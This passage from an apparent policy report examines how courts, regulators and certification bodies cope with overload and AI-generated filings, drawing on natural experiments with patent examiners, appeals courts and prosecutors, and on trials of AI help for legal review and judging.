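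The difference between the number of applications and the number of certificates overstates the backlog. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which covers every designated body, counted 32,898 applications and 18,010 certificates by February 2026. But 9,724 of the applications were for changes to existing certificates. If none of these produced a new certificate, the difference falls from about 14,900 to about 5,200. Some applicants had withdrawn or been refused, and others were waiting for more than one certificate, so the true backlog could be smaller or larger than that.

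After signing a contract, 51 per cent of the certification bodies took 13 to 18 months on average to issue a certificate covering both a company's quality system and a product, and another 41 per cent took longer. Reaching a signed contract took more than two months in about a third of cases.

The manufacturers cause much of this delay. In an earlier survey, manufacturers' work on the file took up 58 per cent of the time and the bodies' work 42 per cent, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. If the bodies worked twice as fast, an 18-month certification would still take about 14 months. Only 14 of the 52 bodies found that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Helping companies submit complete files might save as much time as hiring more staff at the bodies.

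Certification bodies rarely refuse applications for lack of resources, which accounted for only 30 of the 524 reasons for refusal they reported. But that count excludes companies that gave up before applying, and Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* reports that the bodies had long been under pressure to do more assessments than their resources allowed.

### Extended deadlines

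Older certificates were due to expire by May 2024. In 2023 the EU extended that deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, provided the manufacturer applied for a new certificate by May 2024. Applications then rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest increase between any two of the surveys. The extension gave certification bodies more time but also concentrated applications around the May 2024 application deadline.

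It also left devices on sale for up to four and a half more years without an assessment under the stricter rules. This may have harmed some patients, but the surveys count certificates, not injuries, so they cannot show whether it did. Withdrawing thousands of devices for lack of a certificate could also have harmed patients.

A study by the consultancy EY for the European Commission found that more than half of the medical device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the new rules, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. The shortage of assessors explains only part of this, since a company may also drop a product because certification costs more than the product earns.

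The AI Act's timetable looks similarly tight. Governments can start designating bodies under the Act only after further legislation, possibly in early 2027, according to Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*. That leaves about a year and a half before the rules apply to medical devices, roughly as long as many certifications take without AI requirements. Team-NB expects bottlenecks as the deadline approaches. It has an interest in saying so, because its members would benefit from a simpler designation process, but the waiting times support its warning.

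Two provisions should make the AI deadline easier to meet than the medical one. First, bodies already designated for medical devices can assess the AI requirements in the same procedure if their existing approval shows they have the necessary competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Second, AI systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, whereas most existing medical devices needed a new certificate. The exemption avoids a rush to certify old systems, but it also rewards companies for selling a system just before the deadline.

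Updates could create lasting work for certification bodies because, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. AI developers often change their products more frequently than makers of hip implants do, so one product could need reassessment many times.

### Audits that hardly anyone checked in New York

In New York City, employers did publish bias audits under Local Law 144, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did little to check them. The state Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at 32 companies, where the department had found one. According to Timko and Schmidt, these problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results.

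The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. The sample therefore excluded employers that had ignored the law altogether, and the results cannot show how common violations are. An employer may also decide that the law does not apply. As DLA Piper explains, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other factors. An outsider can hardly judge this from a website.

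The department did not routinely check whether employers renewed their audits each year. It has agreed to start doing so, and accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Employers can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the fines have little deterrent effect if hardly anyone checks for violations.

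### Whether fees can pay for enough auditors

Private auditors charge fees, so they can hire when demand rises without waiting for a legislature to approve a larger budget. The medical-device figures partly support this, since the number of designated bodies nearly tripled in five years. At the end of 2025, Team-NB's members had the equivalent of 3,358 full-time employees and 741 full-time contractors assessing devices.

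But a queue does not guarantee more hiring. In 2025 the number of employees doing assessments fell by 8 per cent and the number of contractors by 21 per cent, although new applications kept arriving. The longer deadlines may have made the work less urgent. The survey does not count how many of these people could assess a machine-learning system. A body that wants to add AI experts has to compete with developers for them, which the EU's AI Office already struggles to do.

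The work is also concentrated in a few firms. Two of Team-NB's 41 members had issued more than 1,000 certificates each and six had issued between 300 and 1,000, while half of the members had issued 68 or fewer, so the eight largest must have issued roughly two thirds of the total or more. If one of the largest firms did not seek designation for AI, many manufacturers would have to find another, and the smaller firms might not have enough staff to take them on.

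Paying for an audit also gives the client some influence over it. Illinois bans payments that depend on the result and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have made a similar criticism of the AI Act, which entrusts assessments to private bodies under contract to the providers.

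Laws that require more thorough assessments can take up more of assessors' time. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, found that several of the assessment procedures for products with AI components did not require an audit of the manufacturer's quality management, which includes how the company monitors a product after sale. The amended law, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, now requires an assessment of quality management for high-risk AI in these products. This closes the gap but gives certification bodies more work on each product.

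An auditor can still carry out a required check carelessly, so public officials need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit. Only the Attorney General can enforce Illinois's frontier AI law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer must send the state a redacted copy of each audit report, but a weak audit may look much like a good one on paper. The state could have experts re-examine a random sample rather than repeat every audit. If they re-examined two of every ten audits each year, each audit would have a one-in-five chance of being checked. That could be enough to discourage careless work, provided that auditors with bad results lost future clients.

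## Natural experiments on overload and on limits to filing

A judge's ruling can look much the same on paper whether it took an hour or a week, and caseload figures do not show the difference. If an appeals court that overturns 12 of 100 decisions receives 50 more appeals, all hopeless, it will overturn 12 of 150, and its reversal rate will fall from 12 to 8 per cent even though its judges examine each appeal as carefully as before. The rate could have fallen by the same amount because the judges had become less careful, so the fall alone does not show which happened.

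Natural experiments help to separate these explanations. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control adds work to some offices but not to others, for a reason unrelated to the cases under study. Researchers then compare how the two groups change. If the share of successful appeals falls from 12 to 8 per cent in the courts with extra work and from 12 to 11 per cent in the others, overload probably explains three of the four points, because the rate fell by one point even without the extra work. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which nobody can observe directly.

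The main natural-experiment studies of overload use cases from before ChatGPT's release, so they can show what officials do when they have less time per case, but not how much of that time AI now takes up.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

American patent examiners have a set number of hours for each application, and the number falls each time they are promoted a grade. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these promotions as a natural experiment. An examiner of AI inventions had 45.1 hours per application at the lowest grade studied and 23.4 at the highest. For simple tools, the allowance fell from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

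The study covered about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. It compared each examiner with their own earlier record, so differences in character between senior and junior staff could not explain the result. Supervisors assign applications largely at random within a technical group, so senior examiners do not systematically receive better ones.

Examiners granted 2.9 percentage points more of their applications after moving up from the lowest grade, and nearly 18 points more at the highest grade. In a later version of the paper, which accounts for years of experience, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that halving review time raises the grant rate by as much as 10 to 19 points.

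Examiners with less time grant more patents because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can give a reason for refusing it, and finding that reason often means searching through earlier inventions. The most laborious reason to prove is that the invention is obvious, because the examiner may have to piece the argument together from several documents. After promotion, examiners searched less and refused fewer applications as obvious.

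Frakes and Wasserman checked whether these additional patents were good ones that stricter examiners would have wrongly refused. They looked at what happened to the same inventions at the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar rules but spend more on each application. Inventors whose American patents came from examiners with less time were less likely to get patents there, which suggests that the additional patents were weaker on average.

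Promotion also brings higher pay, and at the top two steps examiners start to sign some or all of their decisions without a colleague's approval. Less supervision might raise grant rates by itself, but it cannot explain the rise at the lower grades, where hours fall and supervision stays the same. Examiners also get pay rises without a promotion, which helps to separate the effect of pay from that of time.

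When the study first appeared in 2014, the office had left most of these time allowances unchanged since 1976. If applications had become longer or more complicated over those decades, the office's capacity had shrunk even without a budget cut.

### Appeals courts flooded with immigration cases

In February 2002 the US Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews deportation orders. The board let single members uphold most orders without giving reasons, and its output doubled. Many more people then appealed to the federal courts, so the board cleared its backlog partly by shifting work to judges.

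About three quarters of these people had their cases in the areas covered by two appeals courts, the Second Circuit around New York and the Ninth Circuit in the western states. Caseloads rose by more than 40 per cent in both courts and by much less in the other appeals courts. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, used this difference to study civil appeals unrelated to deportation, such as disputes over contracts or copyright.

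Before the surge, the Second Circuit overturned at least part of the lower court's decision in about 10 per cent of civil appeals, and the Ninth Circuit in about 13 per cent. Three years into the surge, both rates had fallen by about four percentage points, while the rate in the other courts stayed fairly flat. Roughly a third of appellants who would once have won something were now losing. The fall was at least as large in cases where everyone had a lawyer, so a change in self-represented cases does not explain it.

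The Second Circuit had also been short of judges a few years earlier, when 5 of its 13 seats were empty. It overturned fewer decisions during that period, then more again after the Senate filled four of the seats. Party politics is an unlikely explanation, because both the departures and the new appointments increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents.

Before Huang's study, even judges were unsure whether caseloads affected outcomes. Richard Posner suspected in 1996 that busy appeals courts were correcting fewer mistakes, but ten years later he wrote that they had absorbed the extra work "relatively painlessly". Huang's results support Posner's earlier view.

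It is less clear that the courts made more mistakes. The data do not identify individual judges or record their hours, so the change could have come from shorter hearings, more reliance on clerks or a stricter attitude to technicalities. Huang also points out that appeals judges may be better placed than trial judges to get a case right mainly because they have more time to think. If they lose that time, leaving more decisions alone might be sensible. But nobody announced the change, and the official standards for reviewing decisions stayed the same, so people paying for an appeal had no easy way of knowing that their chances had fallen.

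If AI-drafted lawsuits take up judges' time in the same way, they could reduce the chances of people who have never used a chatbot and whose cases have nothing to do with AI.

### Empty judgeships and dropped prosecutions

A shortage of judges can also change which cases reach a court. Yang (2016), in *Resource Constraints and the Criminal Justice System*, studied what American federal prosecutors do when judgeships are vacant.

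Judges might retire because their court is overloaded, so a simple comparison of courts with and without vacancies could mislead. Yang therefore used vacancies that followed a judge's death, and the date on which judges qualify for a pension, because neither depends on how many cases prosecutors are bringing. Judges qualify once they are at least 65, have served at least ten years, and their age and years of service add up to 80. The data cover all 433 vacancies in the federal trial courts between 1999 and 2010.

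In a draft of the paper, Yang estimates the effects of having one judgeship in ten vacant. Prosecutors declined an additional 0.12 to 0.84 per cent of cases after an arrest, depending on the method of estimation, which is 4 to 27 per cent more than usual. They also dropped more cases after filing charges. The remaining defendants were slightly more likely to plead guilty and less likely to go to prison, probably because prosecutors offered them better deals to avoid a trial. In the published version, Yang estimates the combined effect at 1,000 fewer prison inmates a year, or 1.5 per cent.

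The vacancies did not significantly increase delays. American law requires prosecutors to file formal charges within 30 days of an arrest and to start the trial within 70 days after that, although a judge can extend the second deadline. Prosecutors can lose a case if they miss a deadline, so they have good reason to drop weaker cases before a queue forms. Waiting times alone would therefore not have shown that the vacancies made a difference.

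This may have been good for some defendants and for the public, since the dropped cases were mostly drug cases and may have rested on weak evidence. But defendants who could pay for their own lawyer benefited more than those who could not, and defendants held in jail before trial became more likely to go to prison. The size of the effect is uncertain because many judges who give up their seats keep working part-time, with 63 per cent of a normal caseload on average, so a vacancy often removes less capacity than it seems to.

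### Quality checks on veterans' appeals

An overloaded office could have a second person check some of its decisions. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, did this for nearly 15 years. Its roughly 90 judges decided about 50,000 cases a year, more than two each per working day, and over 425,000 cases were pending, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). A disputed claim took seven years on average to resolve.

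The Board picked 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions at random and gave them to a team of experienced lawyers. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the results for checked and unchecked decisions, using nearly 600,000 cases. Because the selection was random, the two groups should have been alike in every other way.

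Veterans appealed the checked decisions as often as the unchecked ones, and the higher court sent both back to the Board equally often. The estimates are precise enough to rule out anything more than a very small benefit from the checks.

Ho and colleagues think the programme failed because it had two conflicting purposes. It was meant to correct errors, but it also produced the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, usually between 91 and 95 per cent. Every error the reviewers recorded lowered that rate, so the Board had a reason to define errors narrowly. When reviewers found no error and the veteran appealed, the court sent the case back nearly three quarters of the time.

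The share of all approved decisions that were wrong may be lower than three quarters, since veterans with good grounds are more likely to appeal. If 100 of 1,000 approved decisions went to court and the court sent 75 back, it would have found fault with 7.5 per cent of the total. The 900 decisions that were not appealed might contain further errors or none.

*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. David Ames used to run the review office and had come to doubt that it helped veterans. That could have influenced his interpretation but could not have affected which cases the Board selected at random. The congressional watchdog GAO later found that the Board was also monitoring what happened to its decisions in court, but had not fully assessed what caused its common errors.

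The study tests a remedy for poor decisions, and a stricter programme might have worked. It does not test whether overload caused those decisions. It does show that an agency's own accuracy rate can stay high while courts keep finding serious problems.

### Whether overload shows up as delay

Deadlines seem to strongly influence what an overloaded office does. Patent examiners have work quotas that their managers check every two weeks. Some appeals courts make judges explain to their colleagues why an opinion is late. Prosecutors can lose a case if they miss the statutory time limit. All three groups had reasons to avoid delay, and when they were overloaded, their decisions changed instead.

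This makes the American federal courts' record since ChatGPT's release less reassuring. Self-represented cases still end about as quickly as before the surge, but judges may be examining each one less closely.

Researchers could use Huang's method to help find out, by taking cases with lawyers on both sides and comparing districts where self-represented filings rose steeply with districts where they hardly rose. If judges started dismissing more of these cases only where filings rose steeply, overload would be a likely cause. The test would be less clean than Huang's, because lawyers use AI too and the surge has reached most of the country.

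In each situation, overloaded officials moved towards the decision that took the least work to justify. Examiners granted patents, appeals judges left rulings in place and prosecutors dropped cases. This isn't simply leniency, because leniency towards one party is often harshness towards another.

For a regulator with Marta's complaint, that decision would probably be to close the file, which would favour the bank. In a debt case where the borrower never replies, it would probably be to give the creditor what it asks for. Lawmakers can therefore influence who loses when officials are overloaded. If the bank had to prove that it was right to refuse a loan, a hurried official would find in Marta's favour more often, and would sometimes be wrong. This is an inference from a few American institutions, and no study has tested it on complaints about AI.

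### Fees at British employment tribunals

Institutions can also try to reduce the number of cases they receive. Britain did so in July 2013, when the government began charging people to bring claims to employment tribunals, which they had previously been able to do for free. Claims that went to a hearing cost £390 if they were simple, such as those for unpaid wages, and £1,200 if they involved unfair dismissal or discrimination. The government wanted users to pay part of the tribunals' costs and hoped the fees would encourage earlier settlements and discourage weak claims.

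The number of claims fell by about two thirds and stayed low. Fees explain much of the fall. The steep drop began months before May 2014, when the government also made workers contact a conciliation service before they could claim, which may have prevented some cases. After the fees ended in July 2017, claims by individual workers roughly doubled within two years, even though the conciliation rule stayed in force.

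There is no sign that the fees filtered out weak claims. If they had mainly stopped weak claims, a larger share of the remaining ones should have succeeded, but the share was lower than before. This is not conclusive, because most claims never reach a judgment. Employers also had a reason to delay settling until they saw whether the worker would pay for a hearing, which could have changed the mix of cases that tribunals decided.

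A fee mainly deters claims for small amounts, so it is a poor way to filter out weak claims. A worker with clear proof of £200 in unpaid wages would have had to risk £390 to get it. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning £30,000 could expect £3,000 on average, and might well have paid £1,200 to try. Claims for small amounts fell the most. Tribunals could order a losing employer to repay the fee, but the worker had to find the money first and might have trouble getting it back.

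The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and the UK Supreme Court struck them down unanimously in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). The court held that people must be able to afford a fee in practice. Some low- or middle-income households could pay these fees only by giving up ordinary spending they needed for an acceptable standard of living, and fee waivers did not solve this. For many small claims, paying the fee made no financial sense even for people who had the money.

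The court also rejected the idea that tribunals benefit only the people who use them. Employers are more likely to obey the law if they know that workers can enforce it. This resembles Becker's argument about deterrence. A fee that deters workers from filing claims lowers the chance that an employer will have to pay for breaking the law, so a tribunal may receive fewer cases even as violations increase.

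The British figures suggest that fees could easily reduce the number of AI-drafted claims, perhaps by too much. If Australia's Fair Work Commission lost two thirds of the 53,000 to 54,000 cases it forecast for 2025–26, it would have about 18,000 left, well below the roughly 30,000 it received in a typical year before the surge. The same fee would probably have a different effect in Australia, but the example shows how a fee can turn away people who would have claimed even before chatbots existed.

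### Limits aimed at AI-written filings

Authorities had made requests harder to submit in 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Courts are trying their own limits, some of which reduce the number of filings while others reduce the work each filing takes.

| Limit | Number of filings | Work per filing | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Falls | Stays about the same | People with little money or a small claim |
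| Duty to disclose AI use | Changes little | Falls only if staff can trust the answers | Few people, unless a lawyer has to certify the text |
| Page limit | May rise if people split their documents | Falls | People with complicated cases |
| Limit on filings per person | Falls | May rise if people put more into each filing | People with several genuine problems |
| Order against a repeat filer | Falls for that person | Stays about the same | The filer, who may later have a good claim |
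| Shorter answers to irrelevant arguments | Stays about the same | Falls | People who need an explanation of why they lost |

These are likely effects, since nobody seems to have run a natural experiment on any limit designed for AI-written filings.

American courts have different rules on the use of generative AI in filings. Denning reports in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* that some prohibit using it to prepare filings, and others require people to disclose that they used it. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy is that courts should not require disclosure in pleadings, but that everyone remains responsible for what they submit.

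Requiring people to disclose AI use saves little time by itself. Naito argues that if staff cannot verify the answers, they still have to treat every submission as possibly AI-written. The curl project had this problem because people who reported flaws soon stopped admitting they had used AI. Having to disclose AI use may still make some people check their citations.

Beyond a declaration, one Texas court requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document to certify that a lawyer licensed in Texas has checked the AI's contribution against traditional legal sources. This could remove most invented citations, but the rule also applies to self-represented litigants. Someone who used a chatbot because they could not afford a lawyer would have to find one or write the document without AI.

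A court in Cabarrus County, North Carolina, requires people to disclose any use of AI to create or alter evidence, generally 90 days before trial. They do not have to disclose that AI drafted their arguments. Judges can check a citation in minutes, whereas a dispute over a possibly fake recording could interrupt a trial. The rule does not reduce the number of filings, but it gives both sides time to deal with such disputes before trial.

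Length limits are more useful against long filings than against large numbers of filings. American federal appeals courts limit a main brief to 13,000 words in most cases. Chatbots might make such limits fairer, because they can help inexperienced writers shorten a document. But a chatbot could also cut a crucial fact without the writer noticing.

Other limits restrict the number or type of submissions. The computer-science section of the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, and arXiv later introduced a monthly limit per person. Staff can apply the peer-review requirement without judging a paper's content, but it shifts work to the journals and conferences that do the reviewing.

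Naito argues that a right to submit something does not include a right to have it processed immediately, and therefore proposes capping the work that enters review. Courts have to be more careful with such a cap. It would formally preserve the claimant's right, but a decision that arrives years late may be worthless.

A court can restrict one person's filings instead of everyone's. In November 2026 a Florida appeals court told the clerk to reject further filings from a disbarred lawyer unless a member of the Florida Bar in good standing had signed them (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). He had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, many of them AI-generated. He can still be heard if he finds a lawyer who will take the case.

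Such orders can free up a good deal of time when one person causes much of the work, but they do little about a surge of people who each file once. The orders also take up judges' time, because Florida courts must give a person notice and a chance to respond before imposing one. Almost anyone with a chatbot could produce 70 documents in 19 months, which is fewer than four a month.

In October 2026, the British Columbia Court of Appeal took another approach with a self-represented man who had used AI to prepare his submissions. Justice Susan Griffin did not ban him from filing, but warned that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI-generated arguments and will not always have time to explain at length why those arguments are baseless (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings, BCCA justice warns*).

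This saves work on each filing without keeping anybody out. But a judge in a hurry may overlook a good argument among 40 bad ones. A litigant who gets no explanation may also appeal or file again, as many immigrants did when the Board of Immigration Appeals stopped giving reasons. A short list of the issues the judge considers relevant, sent before the hearing, might prevent some of that.

Griffin only suspected that AI had written some of the long and confusing submissions she described, and her ruling did not identify specific AI errors. Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Mach that judges and tribunal members elsewhere in Canada had described the same burden. Alex Mok, a Vancouver lawyer, pointed out that the province already had too few judges for its daily hearings, so limits on AI-written filings would not remove all the delay.

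Governments are also considering fees for information requests. In 2025 the Australian government introduced a bill that proposed an application fee and an end to anonymous requests, partly in response to automated ones. It would also let agencies refuse requests that need more than 40 hours of processing. The fee would reduce the number of requests, and the 40-hour limit would reduce the work on the largest ones. People asking for their own records would not pay, so someone like Marta could still get her file from a public agency for free. Journalists and campaigners would pay for each request, although a document they obtain may be useful to thousands of other people.

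## Controlled trials of AI help for legal and review work

An institution that cannot turn cases away may be able to finish them faster with AI. The best way to test this is a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without AI so that the two groups should otherwise be alike. In law, the participants have mostly been students, but one large trial in Pakistan involved serving judges.

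### Law students with and without AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an early trial of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Law students who used it on realistic legal tasks worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and unevenly.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) then tested two newer tools: OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons through a problem before it answers, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent.

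The tools raised productivity by 50 to 130 per cent in five of the six tasks. At constant quality, gains of that size would mean that a task took 33 to 57 per cent less time, but both tools also improved quality. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis, and Vincent did not add to the number of invented facts and citations, which already take up courts' time. However, the tasks came from private practice. An official deciding a case has to deal fairly with both sides, which someone writing a persuasive letter does not have to do.

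Officials also spend a lot of time reading, and the kind of help they get can affect how much time they save. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), law students worked through legal complaints with either AI summaries or AI highlighting of the original text. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, highlighting cut the time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. One possible reason is that a careful reader has to check a summary against the full document anyway.

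### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

The work in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* is much closer to an official's. Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 real debt collection cases from the Los Angeles court and decided whether each case met seven legal requirements, for example that the debt was not too old to sue over. Some had a "Default Assistant" based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the passages in the file that supported it.

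Students with the assistant judged 94 per cent of the requirements correctly, compared with 88 per cent for those without it, and took 26 per cent less time. Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When students rejected a case over the date of the last payment, they were right 57 per cent of the time with the assistant and 41 per cent without it. Assisted students also noticed 17 of 18 requests for more money than the creditor's complaint allowed, while unaided students noticed 11. The trial provides little evidence on the most serious defects, those that should prevent a judgment altogether, because assisted students caught 9 of 11 and unaided students caught 8.

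The court had missed many such errors. The researchers audited 188 cases in which it had ruled for the creditor. In 4 per cent, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in another 10 per cent the creditor should have received less. A further 32 per cent contained mistakes that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. This fits the pattern of hurried officials choosing the decision that takes the least work to justify.

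The court's lawyers now spend about four minutes on a case. The trial's figures imply that students took about 5.8 minutes per case without the assistant and 4.3 minutes with it, so even the assisted students were slower than the lawyers. At 30,000 cases a year, the lawyers' reviews take about 2,000 hours. Reviewing every case as carefully as the students did would take about 2,900 hours without the assistant and 2,100 with it.

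The assistant would therefore hardly raise the court's throughput, but it could raise the number of these reviews the court can do properly by about a third. Experienced staff might be faster than students with or without AI, so these hours are only a rough guide.

### Serving judges in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial with 1,559 judges, about half of all trial judges in Pakistan. The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family that searches Pakistani laws and more than 128,000 court judgments. They randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive the chatbot and six lectures on how to use it, 180 to receive the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 to receive only the general course.

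The lectures greatly increased how much the judges used the chatbot. Judges who attended them sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had the chatbot but took only the general course. A court that buys licences without training its staff may get very little value from them.

Pakistan publishes figures on resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges who had joined the first round of training in March 2024. In a district where a fifth of the judges had joined, the courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 per cent. Appeals per thousand resolved cases fell by less than 1 per cent.

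That increase is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges raised the whole district's output by 6.3 per cent, each of them must have resolved about 32 per cent more cases. Yet they sent only about five prompts a week, while the average judge in the trial decides about 27 cases a week. Mehmood and colleagues tested whether judges without access also benefited and found no sign of it. The judges did not report longer hours either. Some other difference between districts may have contributed, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

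The evidence on quality is mildly encouraging. Mehmood and colleagues had a language model compare rulings that each judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later ruling higher in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with the chatbot and lectures, and in 42 per cent for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers rated a sample, and their ratings matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's. But a well-written ruling can still be wrong, and in about a fifth of the prompts, judges asked the chatbot for substantial help with the decision itself, such as assessing the right outcome or supplying the reasoning.

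### From a faster task to a faster institution

When AI speeds up one task, an institution's output rises by a smaller proportion, because most of the work on a case lies outside that task. Marta's regulator spends 30 hours on a complaint. Suppose 9 of those hours go on drafting letters and decisions, and AI halves that time, which is within the range that Schwarcz and colleagues found. The complaint then takes 25.5 hours, and the regulator can finish 588 complaints a year instead of 500, an increase of 18 per cent.

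In general, if a task takes a share p of the work on a case, AI makes it s times as fast, and checking the AI's output takes a share c of the original time per case, then

new throughput ÷ old throughput = 1 / (1 − p + p/s + c).

With p = 0.3, s = 2 and no checking, the ratio is 1/0.85, or about 1.18. The table shows how checking reduces the gain.

| Drafting time | Checking time | Total per complaint | Complaints finished per year | Gain |
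|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours (no AI) | None | 30 hours | 500 | |
| 4.5 hours | None | 25.5 hours | 588 | 18 per cent |
| 4.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 27 hours | 556 | 11 per cent |
| 4.5 hours | 3 hours | 28.5 hours | 526 | 5 per cent |
| 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours | 30 hours | 500 | None |
| Almost zero | None | 21 hours | 714 | 43 per cent |

The trials used models well behind the best ones of late 2026, which can often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Current models would probably draft faster and make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 or o1-preview did. But even instant, perfect drafts would raise this regulator's throughput by only 43 per cent, as the last row shows. To raise it further, the regulator would have to use AI for other steps too, such as comparing the bank's records with Marta's papers.

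A later approval step can also cancel the gain. If one senior official has to approve every decision and has time for only 520 a year, faster caseworkers will mostly add to the drafts awaiting approval. If complaints grow by 30 per cent a year, an 18 per cent gain covers about seven months of growth.

### AI in the judge's place

Letting AI decide cases would avoid some of these limits, at least for disputes where the law allows it. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with those of 31 American federal judges. It did not measure time saved, but its results help show what kind of decisions an AI judge might make.

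The judges had taken part in an earlier experiment based on a real war crimes appeal. Each had to uphold or overturn the conviction of a military leader who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The researchers varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed remorseful or defiant. The judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the defiant defendant, although his later attitude should not have mattered legally. The earlier ruling had no significant effect on their decisions.

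Unlike the judges, GPT-4o followed the earlier ruling and disregarded the defendant's attitude. When the ruling supported convicting the remorseful defendant, the model upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only 40 per cent of the judges did. The model never gave reasons that contradicted its own decision, while three of the 31 judges did, perhaps because they had only an hour.

Posner and Saran reject the conclusion that the model was the better judge, because 91 law students had decided much as it did, and few people would want students to replace judges. They argue that experienced judges sometimes depart from a rule for good reasons. But this assumes that experience improved these particular decisions, which can't be tested because there is no agreed correct answer. Following the rule also seems more clearly right in a routine debt case than in a war crimes appeal. Posner and Saran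 suggest that AI might decide low-stakes disputes that call for mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results.

They repeated the experiment with newer models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In 12 of 14 repetitions, the model's decisions were again closer to the students' than to the judges'. One exception was GPT-4.1, the model behind the Default Assistant. It followed the earlier ruling at one randomness setting but tended to do the reverse at another. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found a similar weakness when models interpreted legal texts, as changing the format of a question could lead them to very different conclusions.

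Models did better in a later experiment on which state's or country's law applies to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, they applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got facts or law wrong. Consistency alone is weak evidence of good judgment, however. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that the sentences models chose were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and treated this as a sign of accuracy. A program that gave the judges' average sentence in every case would score perfectly on that measure, even if the average was too harsh.

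### How often people follow wrong advice

If a person keeps the final say, the outcome depends on whether they notice the AI's mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) measured automation bias by asking people to identify something, showing them an AI recommendation and letting them change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9 per cent. If those totals include trials in which the advice was correct, the rates at which people followed wrong advice were higher than these percentages. The experiment did not measure how often people miss problems because the AI has not flagged them.

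Officials may be more careful than typical study participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, the participants were online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. This is reassuring about a caseworker with time to think, but less so about one with four minutes per case who, like an online worker paid by the task, has reason to hurry.

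Effort also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra work. An office that makes staff write a justification when they overrule the software, but not when they accept its output, would therefore encourage them to accept mistakes. Requiring a short reason in both cases would avoid this, but would use up some of the time the software saves.

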